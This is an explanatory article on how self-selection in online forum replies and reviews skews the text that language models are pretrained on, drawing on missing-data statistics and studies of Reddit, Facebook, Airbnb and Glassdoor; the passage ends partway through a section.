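# How self-selection in online replies shapes what language models learn

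## What does it mean for the replies in a training corpus to be self-selected?

Self-selection happens when people decide for themselves whether to appear in a body of data. Online discussion depends on it. Suppose someone asks a household forum whether to repair a ten-year-old washing machine or buy a new one. A thousand people read the question and forty answer it. Of the other 960, some don't know the answer, while others have a view but don't have time to post it, find that someone else already has, or would rather not argue with strangers. A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, may later train on the thread, which contains the question and the forty replies but no record of the 960 people who read it and didn't answer.

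If the forty people who reply think and write much as all thousand readers would, the absence of the other 960 does little harm. But people who reply may know more than the rest, have shorter tempers, or hold firmer opinions, and then the thread gives a slanted picture of its readers. A model trained on millions of such threads may reproduce the habits of people who reply, when its users expect the habits of people in general.

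### How a model learns from the replies it reads

A language model is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that includes books, news articles, computer code and web forums. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that does come next would have received a slightly higher probability. The software repeats this across the whole corpus. *The persona selection model*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". A model that has completed only this stage is called a pretrained model.

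Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the replies, whether or not they are true, polite or typical of the people who read the post. Suppose 24 of the forty replies recommend repair, 12 recommend a new machine and 4 express uncertainty. A model trained on many threads with this split predicts best if it gives a recommendation to repair a probability of about 60%. When it writes its own reply to such a question, it will recommend repair about that often. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to imitate how people reply to a post, given that they reply.

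Models learn to imitate more than wording. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits. For example, it is hard to guess the next line of a quarrel without keeping track of who is angry and about what. On their account, post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant with chosen behaviour, refines one of these characters rather than building a new one from nothing. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they do not extend it from the text a model has read to the people who wrote none. A model with a wide range of characters can presumably play a hesitant person when the context calls for one, but the silence of hesitant people could affect how often it does so unprompted.

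The traits that matter here are dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in how a model responds, such as agreeing, arguing or admitting ignorance. The idea comes from personality psychology. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) defines behavioral dispositions as "the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social contexts" and extends the notion to language models, but warns that a model's answers to a questionnaire about itself may not match what it does. Researchers still dispute whether models have stable dispositions at all, and whether tests built for humans can measure them. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) takes the sceptical side. For forum replies, a disposition can simply mean how often, across many posts of a given sort, a model disagrees, gives a flat verdict or says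 that it does not know.

### Silence as nonresponse

When survey researchers question a sample of people and only some answer, they call the missing answers nonresponse. The 960 leave the same kind of gap. Bailey (2025) notes in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* that even polls that start from a random sample often get no answer from more than 90% of it.

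Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't on the thing being measured. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) explains that the size of this bias depends on how many people stay silent and how far they differ from those who answer. An estimate can therefore be ruined when 30% of people stay silent, yet be unharmed when 96% do, if the 96% would have given the same answers in the same proportions. The bias can also vary between measurements in the same survey. The forty repliers might be typical of the thousand in their views on washing machines but not in how bluntly they write.

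The comparison with surveys is inexact because a pollster asks each person in the sample a question, whereas nobody asks forum readers anything. Many of the 960 never composed an answer, even in their heads. Their missing replies are therefore hypothetical, meaning what each reader would have written if they had written something. "I'm not sure" counts as a reply.

Let x be the post, y the reply that a given reader would write to it, and R whether the reader posts that reply (1 if so, 0 if not). Each pairing of a reader and a post has its own y and R, so the same person can answer one question and skip the next. A lurker, someone who reads a discussion and posts nothing, has R = 0 every time. The reply propensity, P(R = 1 | x, y), is the probability that a reader replies, given the post and what that reader would say. What a reader would write may differ from what the reader privately believes.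 If someone would soften an opinion to suit the mood of the forum, y is the softened version, and if they keep the opinion to themselves, R = 0.

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians now answer by sorting that process into three cases, based on what makes data more or less likely to be missing.

Replies are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the propensity is the same for every post and every reply. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that runs out of batteries. The forum equivalent would be readers who all want to answer every post and are stopped only when their phone dies, which has no connection to the question or their opinion. The forty would then be a random draw from the thousand. Nobody thinks real forums work like this,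 but the case is a useful baseline.

Replies are missing at random (MAR) when the propensity depends on the post but, for any one post, not on the reply: P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x). Despite the name, silence under MAR can follow a strong pattern. The washing machine question might draw a reply from one reader in 25, and a question about inheritance tax from one reader in 500. The corpus would then contain less about inheritance tax than readers' interest would warrant. But if the silent readers of each thread would have given the same mix of replies as those who answered, each thread still represents its own readers, apart from chance variation when there are few replies.

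Replies are missing not at random (MNAR) when the propensity depends on y even with the post held fixed. Suppose most people who saw a new film thought it was all right, but only those who loved or hated it reply to a thread asking whether it is any good. The replies then make the film look divisive. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives nearly the same example from opinion polling, where people with weaker opinions may respond less often.

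Bailey describes two ways MAR can fail, both of which can happen on a forum. First, an unmeasured trait may affect both whether someone responds and what they answer. Confident people, for instance, may be more likely to post and more likely to give an unqualified answer. Second, the answer itself may directly affect whether someone responds, as when a reader whose entire reply would be "no idea" sees no point in posting it. Bailey models the first case as part of the second, because in both cases the people who respond have different answers from those who don't.

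According to the blog post *Survey Statistics*, most standard survey adjustment assumes MAR, meaning that R does not depend on y within groups of similar people. This assumption becomes more plausible as pollsters record more characteristics of both respondents and nonrespondents, but it can still fail. The National Research Council gives the example of people who do volunteer work. They answer surveys more readily than others in the same demographic group, so weighting by demographics cannot remove the excess of volunteers. The problem is worse on a forum, where x includes only the post. No traits of the reader are measured, and any trait that affects both whether readers reply and what they say turns MAR into MNAR.

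Statisticians don't all use these labels the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's original condition applied only to the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, whereas most later authors apply it to every pattern that could have occurred. The equation P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x) follows the later usage. Some authors would call the inheritance tax case "covariate-dependent MCAR", because whether people reply there depends only on the post.

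### Access, replying and retention

Self-selection in replying concerns which of the people who read a post choose to answer it. Access and retention can also make a corpus differ from the public. Access limits who could reply in the first place, since some people are not online or never visit the forum in question. Retention affects replies after people post them, since some never reach the corpus because moderators delete them, ranking buries them or developers filter them out.

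*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) offers a similar scheme for researchers who study the public through the traces people leave online. Its "platform coverage error" is the mismatch between the people a researcher wants to learn about and the people a platform represents, which corresponds to access. It has separate terms for the errors introduced when researchers select some posts and users and discard others, which corresponds roughly to retention. An example from language models is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its developers gathered text from web pages linked in Reddit submissions with at least three upvotes (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022), so Reddit users' votes helped determine which pages the model was trained on, regardless of who wrote them.

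In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) uses the symbol R for any process by which a person's value ends up in a dataset, whether the person reported it, an office recorded it or a respondent agreed to answer. In the forum examples, R covers only the reader's own choice whether to reply.

Limiting "self-selection" to readers' choice of whether to reply is useful because unequal internet access and developers' filtering of replies are separate problems with different remedies. Giving everyone internet access would not make a shy reader post, and keeping every reply in the corpus would not supply the views of readers who never replied. The comparison group for access is a wider population, such as a country's adults, whereas for replying it is the people who saw the post.

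However, it is hard to tell from the data whether someone read a post without replying or never visited the platform. Sen and colleagues observe that users who leave no relevant trace are in effect non-respondents, and that for practical purposes a researcher cannot distinguish this from a gap in the platform's coverage.

### Why the skew is hidden

Even when few people respond to a survey, the pollster knows which people the survey approached and which of them answered, and often knows something about the others, such as where they live. In the notation of Seaman and colleagues, each value that could have been observed has an indicator, R, which is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it is missing. A training corpus contains only the cases with R = 1 and has no record of the rest. A thread with forty replies reads the same whether a hundred people saw it or a hundred thousand. Websites often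 log views, but Sen and colleagues note that these records may not be linked to accounts and that platforms may not share them. Even a view count would show only how many readers stayed silent, not what they would have said.

Training does not expose the problem either. It scores a model on how well it predicts the text it is given, so a model that reproduces the 24, 12 and 4 split of the washing machine thread scores well even if the forty who replied misrepresent the thousand.

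However carefully we read the replies, they can't tell us what the whole readership thinks. In Bailey's polling example, a survey that finds 40% approval of a politician could come from a public with 60% approval whose keenest supporters avoid pollsters, or from one with 20% approval whose keenest supporters seek them out. The washing machine thread is ambiguous in the same way. The table shows two invented crowds of a thousand readers and the chance that each kind of reader replies.

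| Reply the reader would give | Replies in the thread | Crowd A: readers | Crowd A: chance of replying | Crowd B: readers | Crowd B: chance of replying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair it | 24 | 600 | 4% | 300 | 8% |
| Buy a new one | 12 | 300 | 4% | 200 | 6% |
| Not sure | 4 | 100 | 4% | 500 | 0.8% |

Two crowds of readers can leave the same forty replies to a question even if one crowd is much less sure of the answer. In crowd A, one reader in ten is unsure, and readers are equally likely to reply whatever their answer. In crowd B, half the readers are unsure, but almost none of the unsure readers reply. A model trained on the forty replies learns the same thing from either crowd.

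## Who replies online, and does it depend on what they would say?

Either of the two crowds could have written the washing machine thread, so researchers who want to know how repliers differ from readers need another way to learn about the readers who stay silent. Some recruit people before a discussion starts and watch who speaks up. Others ask or pay people who would normally stay silent to post a reply. These studies are about people, not language models, and most of them deal with politics or customer reviews.

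To show that replies are missing not at random (MNAR), researchers need evidence about y, the reply a silent reader would have written to the same post. A finding that men post more than women, for example, shows who replies but not that the replies are slanted.

### A small share of users writes much of the text

Researchers keep finding that a tiny group of very active users writes most of the political content on social media, while most other users only read (Iyer, 2025, *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*). Researchers use the term "power users" for people who post far more than most participants.

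In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) looked at how many accounts post very abusive comments on the discussion site Reddit. They used data that Kumar, Hancock and Durumeric (2023) had gathered over 18 months for *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*. The abuse scores came from Perspective, a Google program that estimates what share of people would call a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away. Only 3.1% of active accounts had posted even one comment that reached a strict threshold of 0.9 for severe toxicity, but those accounts wrote a third of everything on the site.

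Most of what these accounts wrote was not toxic, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of Reddit is toxic. Kumar and colleagues counted a little over 14 million toxic comments, and Lee and colleagues put the accounts' total output at more than 559 million comments. On those figures, about one comment in forty was toxic.

The 3.1% figure also depends on how much people write as well as how rude they are. The accounts averaged about 600 comments each. Suppose every comment on the site has a 1 in 500 chance of crossing the threshold, whoever writes it. Someone who writes 600 comments then has about a 70% chance of crossing it at least once, and someone who writes ten has about a 2% chance, although neither is ruder.

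The result also depends heavily on the threshold. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8, the share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment rose to 13.9%, and at 0.5 it reached 33.1%. *Assessing the toxicity of Reddit comments*, published in PeerJ, used a different measure of toxicity and found that 13.28% of more than 1.2 million users had posted toxic comments.

Ordinary readers overestimate how many people write toxic comments. Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. In the first of the three surveys, people were close about how much of the site's content these accounts write (they guessed 38%, and the actual share was 33%), but they thought it came from far more people than it did. A pretraining corpus can lead to the same mistake because each comment is a separate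 example, so someone who writes 600 comments supplies 600 examples and a lurker supplies none.

### Recruiting people before they decide whether to post

Most research on online discussion starts from what people have posted, which excludes lurkers. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) surveyed people before the discussions began. They recruited Americans through advertisements on Reddit and, after the survey, admitted 520 of them to six private subreddits created for the study. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted statements on 20 political issues, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and invited discussion. Every week they also asked participants what they thought of the group and its conversations. In total, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, an average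 of about 18 each, and the most active person wrote 114.

That left 189 people who wrote nothing. Oswald and colleagues excluded from the analysis those who had also ignored every weekly survey, since these people had probably stopped paying attention. They classified the rest as lurkers.

The analysis used a hurdle model, which treats the decision to post at all separately from the decision about how much to post. Let N be the number of comments a participant writes, and let z be some characteristic of that participant, such as how toxic they find the discussion. The first part of the model estimates the odds of clearing the hurdle and writing at least one comment:

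log [P(N > 0) / P(N = 0)] = a + bz

The second part leaves the lurkers out. It treats the number of comments among everyone else as a Poisson count, a standard model for how often something happens, adjusted because nobody in this group can have a count of zero. The rate λ of that count depends on the same characteristic:

log λ = c + dz

A negative b means that people with higher z are more likely to lurk. A positive d means that, among people who post, those with higher z post more. A single regression on N would estimate only one overall direction for z, whereas b and d can have opposite signs.

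People who saw the group as toxic, polarised, disrespectful or ignorant were more likely to write nothing. But among people who wrote at least one comment, the strongest predictors of writing more were seeing the discussion as toxic, the group as polarised and its members as not knowledgeable. Age, gender and education did not predict who lurked. Among those who commented, men, people with a strong interest in politics and people who said they often commented online wrote more than others.

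So a person who finds a forum unpleasant may be especially likely to say nothing or especially likely to say a lot. The influence may also work the other way. Oswald and colleagues measured these perceptions during the discussions, and someone who spends a month arguing may come to see the group as hostile because of the arguments. To check whether the perceptions merely reflected real differences between the six groups, the researchers scored every comment with Perspective. A group's measured toxicity correlated only weakly (0.15) with how toxic its members thought it was. Both the measured toxicity and the part of people's perceptions that it could not explain predicted participation, but the study had only six values of measured toxicity to compare, one for each group.

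The experiment also tested two ways to narrow the gap between lurkers and power users. In two groups, participants earned $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In another two, the researchers reminded people to stay civil and switched on some of Reddit's automatic moderation. The last two groups had neither. Oswald and colleagues compared the groups using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person writes everything. Payment lowered the coefficient, but not by much given how generous the offer was. The civility reminders and moderation had no detectable effect.

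Neither treatment made the comments less toxic. There was little room for improvement, since the average comment scored 0.11 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. The participants mostly leaned left and largely agreed with one another, and their comments elsewhere on Reddit averaged 0.14. The discussions they called toxic were therefore usually fairly tame, and the results may not carry over to forums where people routinely insult each other.

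Payment may also have changed which people wrote the most. In the paid groups, participants who found the discussion respectful and constructive tended to write more comments, the reverse of the pattern among active participants overall. Oswald and colleagues are unsure why, but the money may have brought in people who would otherwise have had no reason to keep contributing to a pleasant conversation.

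The researchers never asked lurkers to write the comments they had held back, so the experiment does not show how those comments would have differed from the ones people posted. Some participants said they "could not add anything", which suggests that some people stay quiet because they lack knowledge, or confidence in what they know.

### Do people hide unpopular opinions?

According to one well-known theory, whether people stay silent depends directly on what they would say. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, proposed that people keep quiet when they believe their opinion is unpopular. Their silence makes the opinion seem rarer than it is, which gives others who hold it more reason to keep quiet too. She called this the spiral of silence. If it happens on a forum, the reply propensity falls as y moves away from what the reader takes to be the majority view, and the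 corpus exaggerates how much people agree.

In a more general account by the economist Timur Kuran, which Oswald and colleagues summarise, people deciding whether to speak weigh their stake in the issue, the damage to their reputation and the satisfaction of saying what they really think. Disagreeing with the majority could then make someone more likely to speak, if the satisfaction outweighs the damage to their reputation.

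Oswald and colleagues found that, among participants who commented at least once, those who felt further from the group's opinions wrote more comments. The spiral of silence theory predicts the opposite. The researchers suggest that people who strongly disagree may speak up while moderates stay quiet. The finding is only weak evidence against the theory because it covers people who had posted, and the theory is mainly about people who never do. Like-minded groups on a private forum are also a weak test of the theory, since dissenters there risk little more than downvotes from strangers.

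### What frequent commenters are like

*The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) compared Americans who say they comment on politics online with those who don't. It used two existing national surveys and a new one of 2,200 people, which YouGov carried out for the study in 2018. Commenters reported more interest in politics than non-commenters, by 12 to 24 percentage points depending on the survey. They were also more likely to identify strongly with a party, and they scored higher on what psychologists call the need to evaluate, a tendency to form opinions about everything and to dislike staying neutral.

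Commenters were also further apart politically. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, one of the two existing surveys, Kim and colleagues scored attitudes to immigration from 0 to 1, with 1 the most restrictive. Among people who had not posted about politics in the past year, Democrats averaged about 0.39 and Republicans 0.53. Among those who had, Democrats averaged 0.30 and Republicans 0.58, a gap twice as wide. With equal numbers from each party, the overall average would hardly differ between the two groups (0.46 for non-commenters and 0.44 for commenters), so someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that commenters were typical.

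Whether people reply seems to depend on their temper as well as their opinion. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The Social Media Discourse of Engaged Partisans Is Toxic*, analysed hundreds of millions of Reddit comments by more than 6.3 million users. They wanted to know whether political forums are bad-tempered because politics makes people angry or because people who are rude everywhere are drawn to politics. They compared users' comments in forums with no political slant, after removing any comments about politics. In these comments, users who also posted in forums dominated by one political side were ruder than users who never did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Users who posted in both left-wing and right-wing forums were ruder still, by about half a standard deviation.

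Mamakos and Finkel also considered whether people learn to be rude in political forums and then behave that way elsewhere. When they followed the same users over time, previous activity in partisan forums explained almost none of the variation in how toxic the users were in neutral ones. That favours the view that rude people seek out partisan forums. It does not directly explain lurking, because the study compared people who post in different places, all of whom had posted at least five comments, and so excluded readers who never post.

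### Asking people for the comments they would not have posted

Kim and colleagues came closest to seeing what silent readers would write. They collected all 6,485,910 comments under 11,305 news posts on the Facebook pages of 33 news outlets and programmes over 11 days in October 2018. Later that month and in early November, they showed each of the 2,200 people in the YouGov survey three of these posts, favouring those that had drawn the most reactions. They asked whether the person would comment on each post if it appeared on Facebook. Everyone then had to write a comment, and those who had said no were asked what they would say if they had to comment.

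The answers provide an estimate of y for people with R = 0, which a corpus lacks. Kim and colleagues scored the survey comments and the real ones with Perspective. They also had human judges compare 2,000 comments in pairs, and the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with Perspective's scores. The main comparison uses only posts that people in the survey had seen, which leaves about 1.19 million Facebook comments on 457 articles and 6,567 comments from the survey.

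| Source of comments | Mean toxicity (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Survey: would definitely not comment on this post | 0.17 |
| Survey: would probably not comment | 0.19 |
| Survey: would probably comment | 0.21 |
| Survey: would definitely comment | 0.26 |
| Survey: never writes about politics on Facebook | 0.18 |
| Survey: writes about politics on Facebook about once a day or more | 0.22 |
| Survey: all comments | 0.19 |
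| Facebook: real comments on the same posts | 0.33 |

The first four rows are a fairly direct test of whether replies are missing at random (MAR). If they are, then by Bayes's rule people who reply to a post and people who don't would write the same mix of replies to it:

P(y | x, R = 1) = P(y | x, R = 0)

The more willing people in the survey were to comment, the more toxic their comments were. When Kim and colleagues compared people who had seen the same post, those who would definitely comment still scored 0.08 higher on toxicity than those who definitely would not. That gap is about twice as large as the gap between people who write about politics every day and people who never do. Willingness to answer a particular post therefore predicts the tone of the reply better than a general habit of posting does.

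These results call for caution because people may misjudge whether they would really comment, and those who didn't want to may have put little effort into the task. About a third of the survey comments were two words or fewer, and a reply such as "no comment" is bound to score as polite. The comparison by willingness includes these short replies, so some of the apparent mildness of reluctant people could be indifference.

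The study's main result is the larger difference, between average toxicity of 0.186 in the survey and 0.330 on Facebook. Kim and colleagues describe real comments as about 77% more toxic than those of the general public and attribute the difference largely to self-selection. But self-selection alone doesn't seem to explain it, because the comments of people who choose to comment were much milder in the survey than on Facebook. People who post about politics daily averaged 0.22 in the survey, only about a quarter of the way from the survey average to the Facebook average. Even people who would definitely have commented on the post they were shown averaged 0.26, about halfway.

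Part of the difference comes from which articles people commented on. Facebook comments are concentrated on the most contentious stories, whereas the survey spread its comments more evenly. When comments on the same article are compared, the gap between Facebook and the survey shrinks from 0.143 to 0.107. It shrinks further, to 0.073, when the survey group is limited to people who say they comment daily, so about two-thirds of the within-article gap remains.

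Several other things could explain the rest of the gap. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, people may behave better than usual in a survey. The most prolific commenters also account for a larger share of comments on Facebook, where they can post dozens of times, than in a survey that asks everyone for three. And the survey represents the country, whereas the people who see a news outlet's Facebook posts are its followers and their friends. Nearly 60% of the Facebook comments in the comparison were on posts from conservative outlets, while 27% of the people in the survey called themselves Republicans. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who sees the posts, and would exist even if every reader replied.

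Another possible cause is the comments already on the page. Kim and colleagues tested this in their survey by randomly choosing, for each post, whether to show its two most-liked real comments. When those comments were fairly civil, seeing them made no difference. When they were extremely toxic, with scores around 0.9, people who saw them wrote comments with an average toxicity score of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for people who saw the same kind of post without them.

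Seeing the toxic comments changed what people wrote (y) but had no measurable effect on whether they were willing to comment (R). A nasty thread may therefore partly reflect ordinary people responding in kind, and a researcher who ignored this would attribute too much of the nastiness to self-selection. Because earlier comments can affect a reply, x has to include the comments already beneath the post as well as the post itself.

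This seems to conflict with Oswald and colleagues' finding that lurkers perceive more toxicity than people who post. Both results could be right, since a pair of rude comments in a survey may not discourage anyone, while a month in a group that feels hostile might. It is also possible that toxicity does not silence people, and that those who were never going to join in judge the conversation more harshly.

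### Paying people to leave reviews

Customer reviews are easier to study than comments because a star rating reduces the reply to a number. A company can also run an experiment by randomly encouraging some customers to post. If the extra ratings differ from those posted without encouragement, customers who would have stayed silent hold different views from those who post unprompted.

In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed such an experiment, which Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 rental homes that had no reviews yet. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not left a review eight or nine days after checking out. For a random half of the homes, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon in exchange for a review. The coupon raised the share of reminded guests who left a review from 24.19% to 37.05%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars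 to 4.41.

A fall of 0.07 stars looks trivial, but most of the reviews in the coupon group would have appeared anyway. Suppose the coupon did not change what those guests wrote and put nobody off reviewing. The average rating m among guests who reviewed only because of the coupon then follows from

24.19 × 4.48 + 12.86 × m = 37.05 × 4.41

which gives an m of about 4.28. The guests whom the coupon persuaded were thus about 0.2 stars less satisfied than the guests who needed no persuading. They gave fewer five-star ratings and more ratings of three or four stars.

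These guests do not represent everyone who stayed silent. More than 60% of guests ignored the coupon too, and Fradkin and Holtz found that stays leading to a complaint to Airbnb were still less likely to be reviewed than other stays, so some of the worst experiences went unreviewed. The coupon also appealed to guests on a budget, so the additional reviews came disproportionately from shorter and cheaper stays. If cheaper stays are also worse, part of the difference in ratings comes from the homes, and an analyst could adjust for it using the price and length of each stay. On earlier trips, the new reviewers had given five stars about as often as other guests, so they were not harsher by nature.

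Mildly disappointed Airbnb guests seem less likely to leave reviews, which makes the homes look better than they are. Fradkin and Holtz cite earlier research on online marketplaces, including studies of eBay feedback, in which satisfied customers were also more likely to post.

Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, report a different pattern among employees reviewing their employers, with people who hold extreme opinions more likely to post than people who hold moderate ones. In a draft of the paper, they examined 188,623 reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate the companies they work for. Glassdoor lets a new visitor look at three pieces of information, such as salaries or reviews, and then asks for a contribution before showing more. Some people therefore write reviews to keep browsing, while others come to the site because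 they have something to say.

The unprompted reviews were more extreme. After adjusting for age, education, industry and other recorded characteristics, Marinescu and colleagues found that they were 1.4 percentage points more likely than prompted reviews to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. The average rating differed by only 0.035 stars, but some industries ranked differently. Advertising, for example, ranked above consulting in the unprompted reviews and below it in the prompted ones. The comparison was not randomized, however. People who see the prompt are often looking for a new job, and some employers encourage satisfied staff to post without being prompted by the site.

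To get round this, Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment with 639 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some had to rate their main employer to receive their payment, and others could decline. Without a bonus, two-thirds of those who could decline agreed to give a rating. A bonus of 15 cents, on top of a basic payment of 20 cents, raised that to 84%.

The draft gives an average rating of 2.30 stars among people with a choice and no bonus, against 4.02 among those who had to answer. The number of people in the comparison is about the size of the two full groups, which implies that the first average includes people who declined, apparently as ratings of zero. That would explain much of the difference. Without them, the average for people who chose to answer is about 3.5 stars. Even the remaining gap is too large for self-selection alone, because the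 people who declined would have had to average more than five stars out of five. When Marinescu and colleagues compared how the ratings were spread, the result also fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.074). The experiment offers a hint that unhappy employees are keener to answer, but it is weak evidence of how much keener they are.

Another Airbnb experiment shows that getting more people to reply can also change what they say. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) studied a change that hid the guest's and host's reviews until both had written one or the deadline had passed. More people left reviews, and ratings fell. But the change also stopped people from answering a bad review with a bad one, or a kind review with a kind one. To learn what silent people would say, researchers need a response instrument,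 which changes whether people reply without changing what they would say. A coupon probably comes closer to this than hidden reviews do, although guests might feel they owe a kinder review to a company that pays them. Fradkin and Holtz found some sign of that, because guests who reviewed for the coupon had had worse stays than other guests who gave the same number of stars.

### Which findings depend on the reply itself

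In some studies, the researchers knew only the traits of people who stayed silent, or nothing about them, so the results describe who replies. In others, they obtained the missing replies or a reasonable substitute, so the results provide evidence on whether replying depends on what a person would say.

| Finding | What researchers knew about silent people | What it is evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- |
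| 3.1% of Reddit accounts wrote a third of the content (Lee and colleagues) | Nothing | Who replies |
| Lurkers saw more toxicity in the discussion (Oswald and colleagues) | Traits and perceptions | Who replies |
| Commenters held more polarised views (Kim and colleagues) | Traits and political opinions | Who replies, with a hint of dependence on the reply |
| Users of partisan forums were ruder elsewhere (Mamakos and Finkel) | Nothing | Who replies, and where |
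| Keener commenters wrote more toxic comments on the same post (Kim and colleagues) | The comment they would write if they had to | Dependence on the reply |
| A coupon brought in lower ratings (Fradkin and Holtz) | Ratings from those whom a coupon could persuade | Dependence on the reply, partly through the type of stay |
| Unprompted employer reviews were more extreme (Marinescu and colleagues) | Reviews from people who wanted access to the site | Possible dependence on the reply |

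The polarisation result falls between the two groups. Someone's opinion on immigration is a good guide to what they would write under a post about immigration, so if people with strong opinions comment more, the missing replies are probably more moderate. But the survey questions were about commenting on politics in general, so the answers can't be used to compare people who had read the same post. People with strong opinions may comment more only because they see more political posts.

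Where there is evidence that replying depends on what people would say, the silent people do not differ consistently from those who reply. They were more polite under news posts, somewhat less satisfied on Airbnb and more moderate on Glassdoor. Knowing that replies are self-selected is therefore not enough to tell how they are biased. The experiments also covered only opinions and ratings. None asked silent readers a factual question, to which the missing reply might often have been "I don't know".

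## What does a model learn when the silent are missing?

None of the experiments on silent readers asked a factual question, but an invented example shows how silence could distort the answers to one. Suppose 1,000 people read a forum question with one right answer. Of them, 100 know the answer, 300 believe something wrong and 600 don't know. Those who know the answer reply with probability 0.2. Those with a wrong answer are a little less sure of themselves and reply with probability 0.05. Those who don't know rarely see any point in saying so, and reply with probability 0.002.

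| Reply the reader would give | Readers | Reply propensity | Expected replies | Share of readers | Share of replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 10% | 55.2% |
| Wrong answer | 300 | 0.05 | 15 | 30% | 41.4% |
| "I don't know" | 600 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 60% | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.0362 (average) | 36.2 | 100% | 100% |

Self-selection hides how few readers have an answer. Most don't, but only about one reply in thirty is an "I don't know," and about 30% of such threads would contain none. Self-selection also makes the answers more accurate. Of the readers who have an answer, 25% are right, compared with 57% of the answers in the thread.

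### The selection formula

The same calculation works for any post x and any reply y. Pick a reader at random. The probability that this reader would write y and also posts it is

P(y, R = 1 | x) = p(y | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y)

For the correct answer, this is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 20 readers in 1,000. Adding up the same product for every possible reply gives the share of readers who post anything:

P(R = 1 | x) = 0.02 + 0.015 + 0.0012 = 0.0362

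The thread contains only the people who posted, so the share of its replies that are y is the first quantity divided by the second:

p(y | x, R = 1) = p(y | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y) / P(R = 1 | x)

The fraction on the right is the propensity of people who would write y divided by the average propensity. For correct answers it is 0.2 / 0.0362, or about 5.5, which raises their share from 10% to 55%. For "I don't know" it is about 0.055, which cuts the share from 60% to 3.3%.

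Statisticians use the same formula for many other kinds of selection. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) gives the general version, in which the observed distribution is proportional to the original distribution multiplied by a "biasing or weight function". On a forum, this function is the reply propensity.

The formula is often easier to use in terms of odds. For two kinds of reply, a and b, the average propensity cancels out:

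p(a | x, R = 1) / p(b | x, R = 1) = [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] × [P(R = 1 | x, a) / P(R = 1 | x, b)]

Among the readers, the odds of a correct answer versus "I don't know" are 1 to 6. People who know are 100 times as likely to reply, so the odds in the thread are 100 to 6, or about 17 to 1. Only the ratio of the two groups' reply rates matters, so if everyone became twice as likely to reply, the thread would have twice as many replies in the same proportions.

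*Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (Maity, 2025) gives a related formula that compares people who reply with people who don't, rather than with everyone. Its multiplier is a ratio of odds of replying. In the example it is about 125 instead of 100, a small difference because nearly everyone is silent.

Pretraining pushes a model towards p(y | x, R = 1), the mix of replies in the thread. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the corpus. With natural logarithms, the error would be about 0.81 if the model's probabilities matched the three replies' shares of the thread, and about 1.79 if they matched the replies' shares among the readers. Training would therefore push a model away from the right figures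 for the readers.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) state in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a pretrained model approaches the distribution of what humans write if the corpus is representative. They also had pretrained models write eight continuations for each of 1,024 Reddit conversations and compared these with what people had written, using a score on which 1 means the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chatbot conversations. But the human text in this test also came only from people who had posted, so a model could score close to 1 and still be badly wrong about people who read without posting.

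### When the post does not explain who replies

If replies are missing at random (MAR), the fraction in the formula is 1, so the replies have the same distribution as the readers' answers. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) derived the same result for classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign labels.

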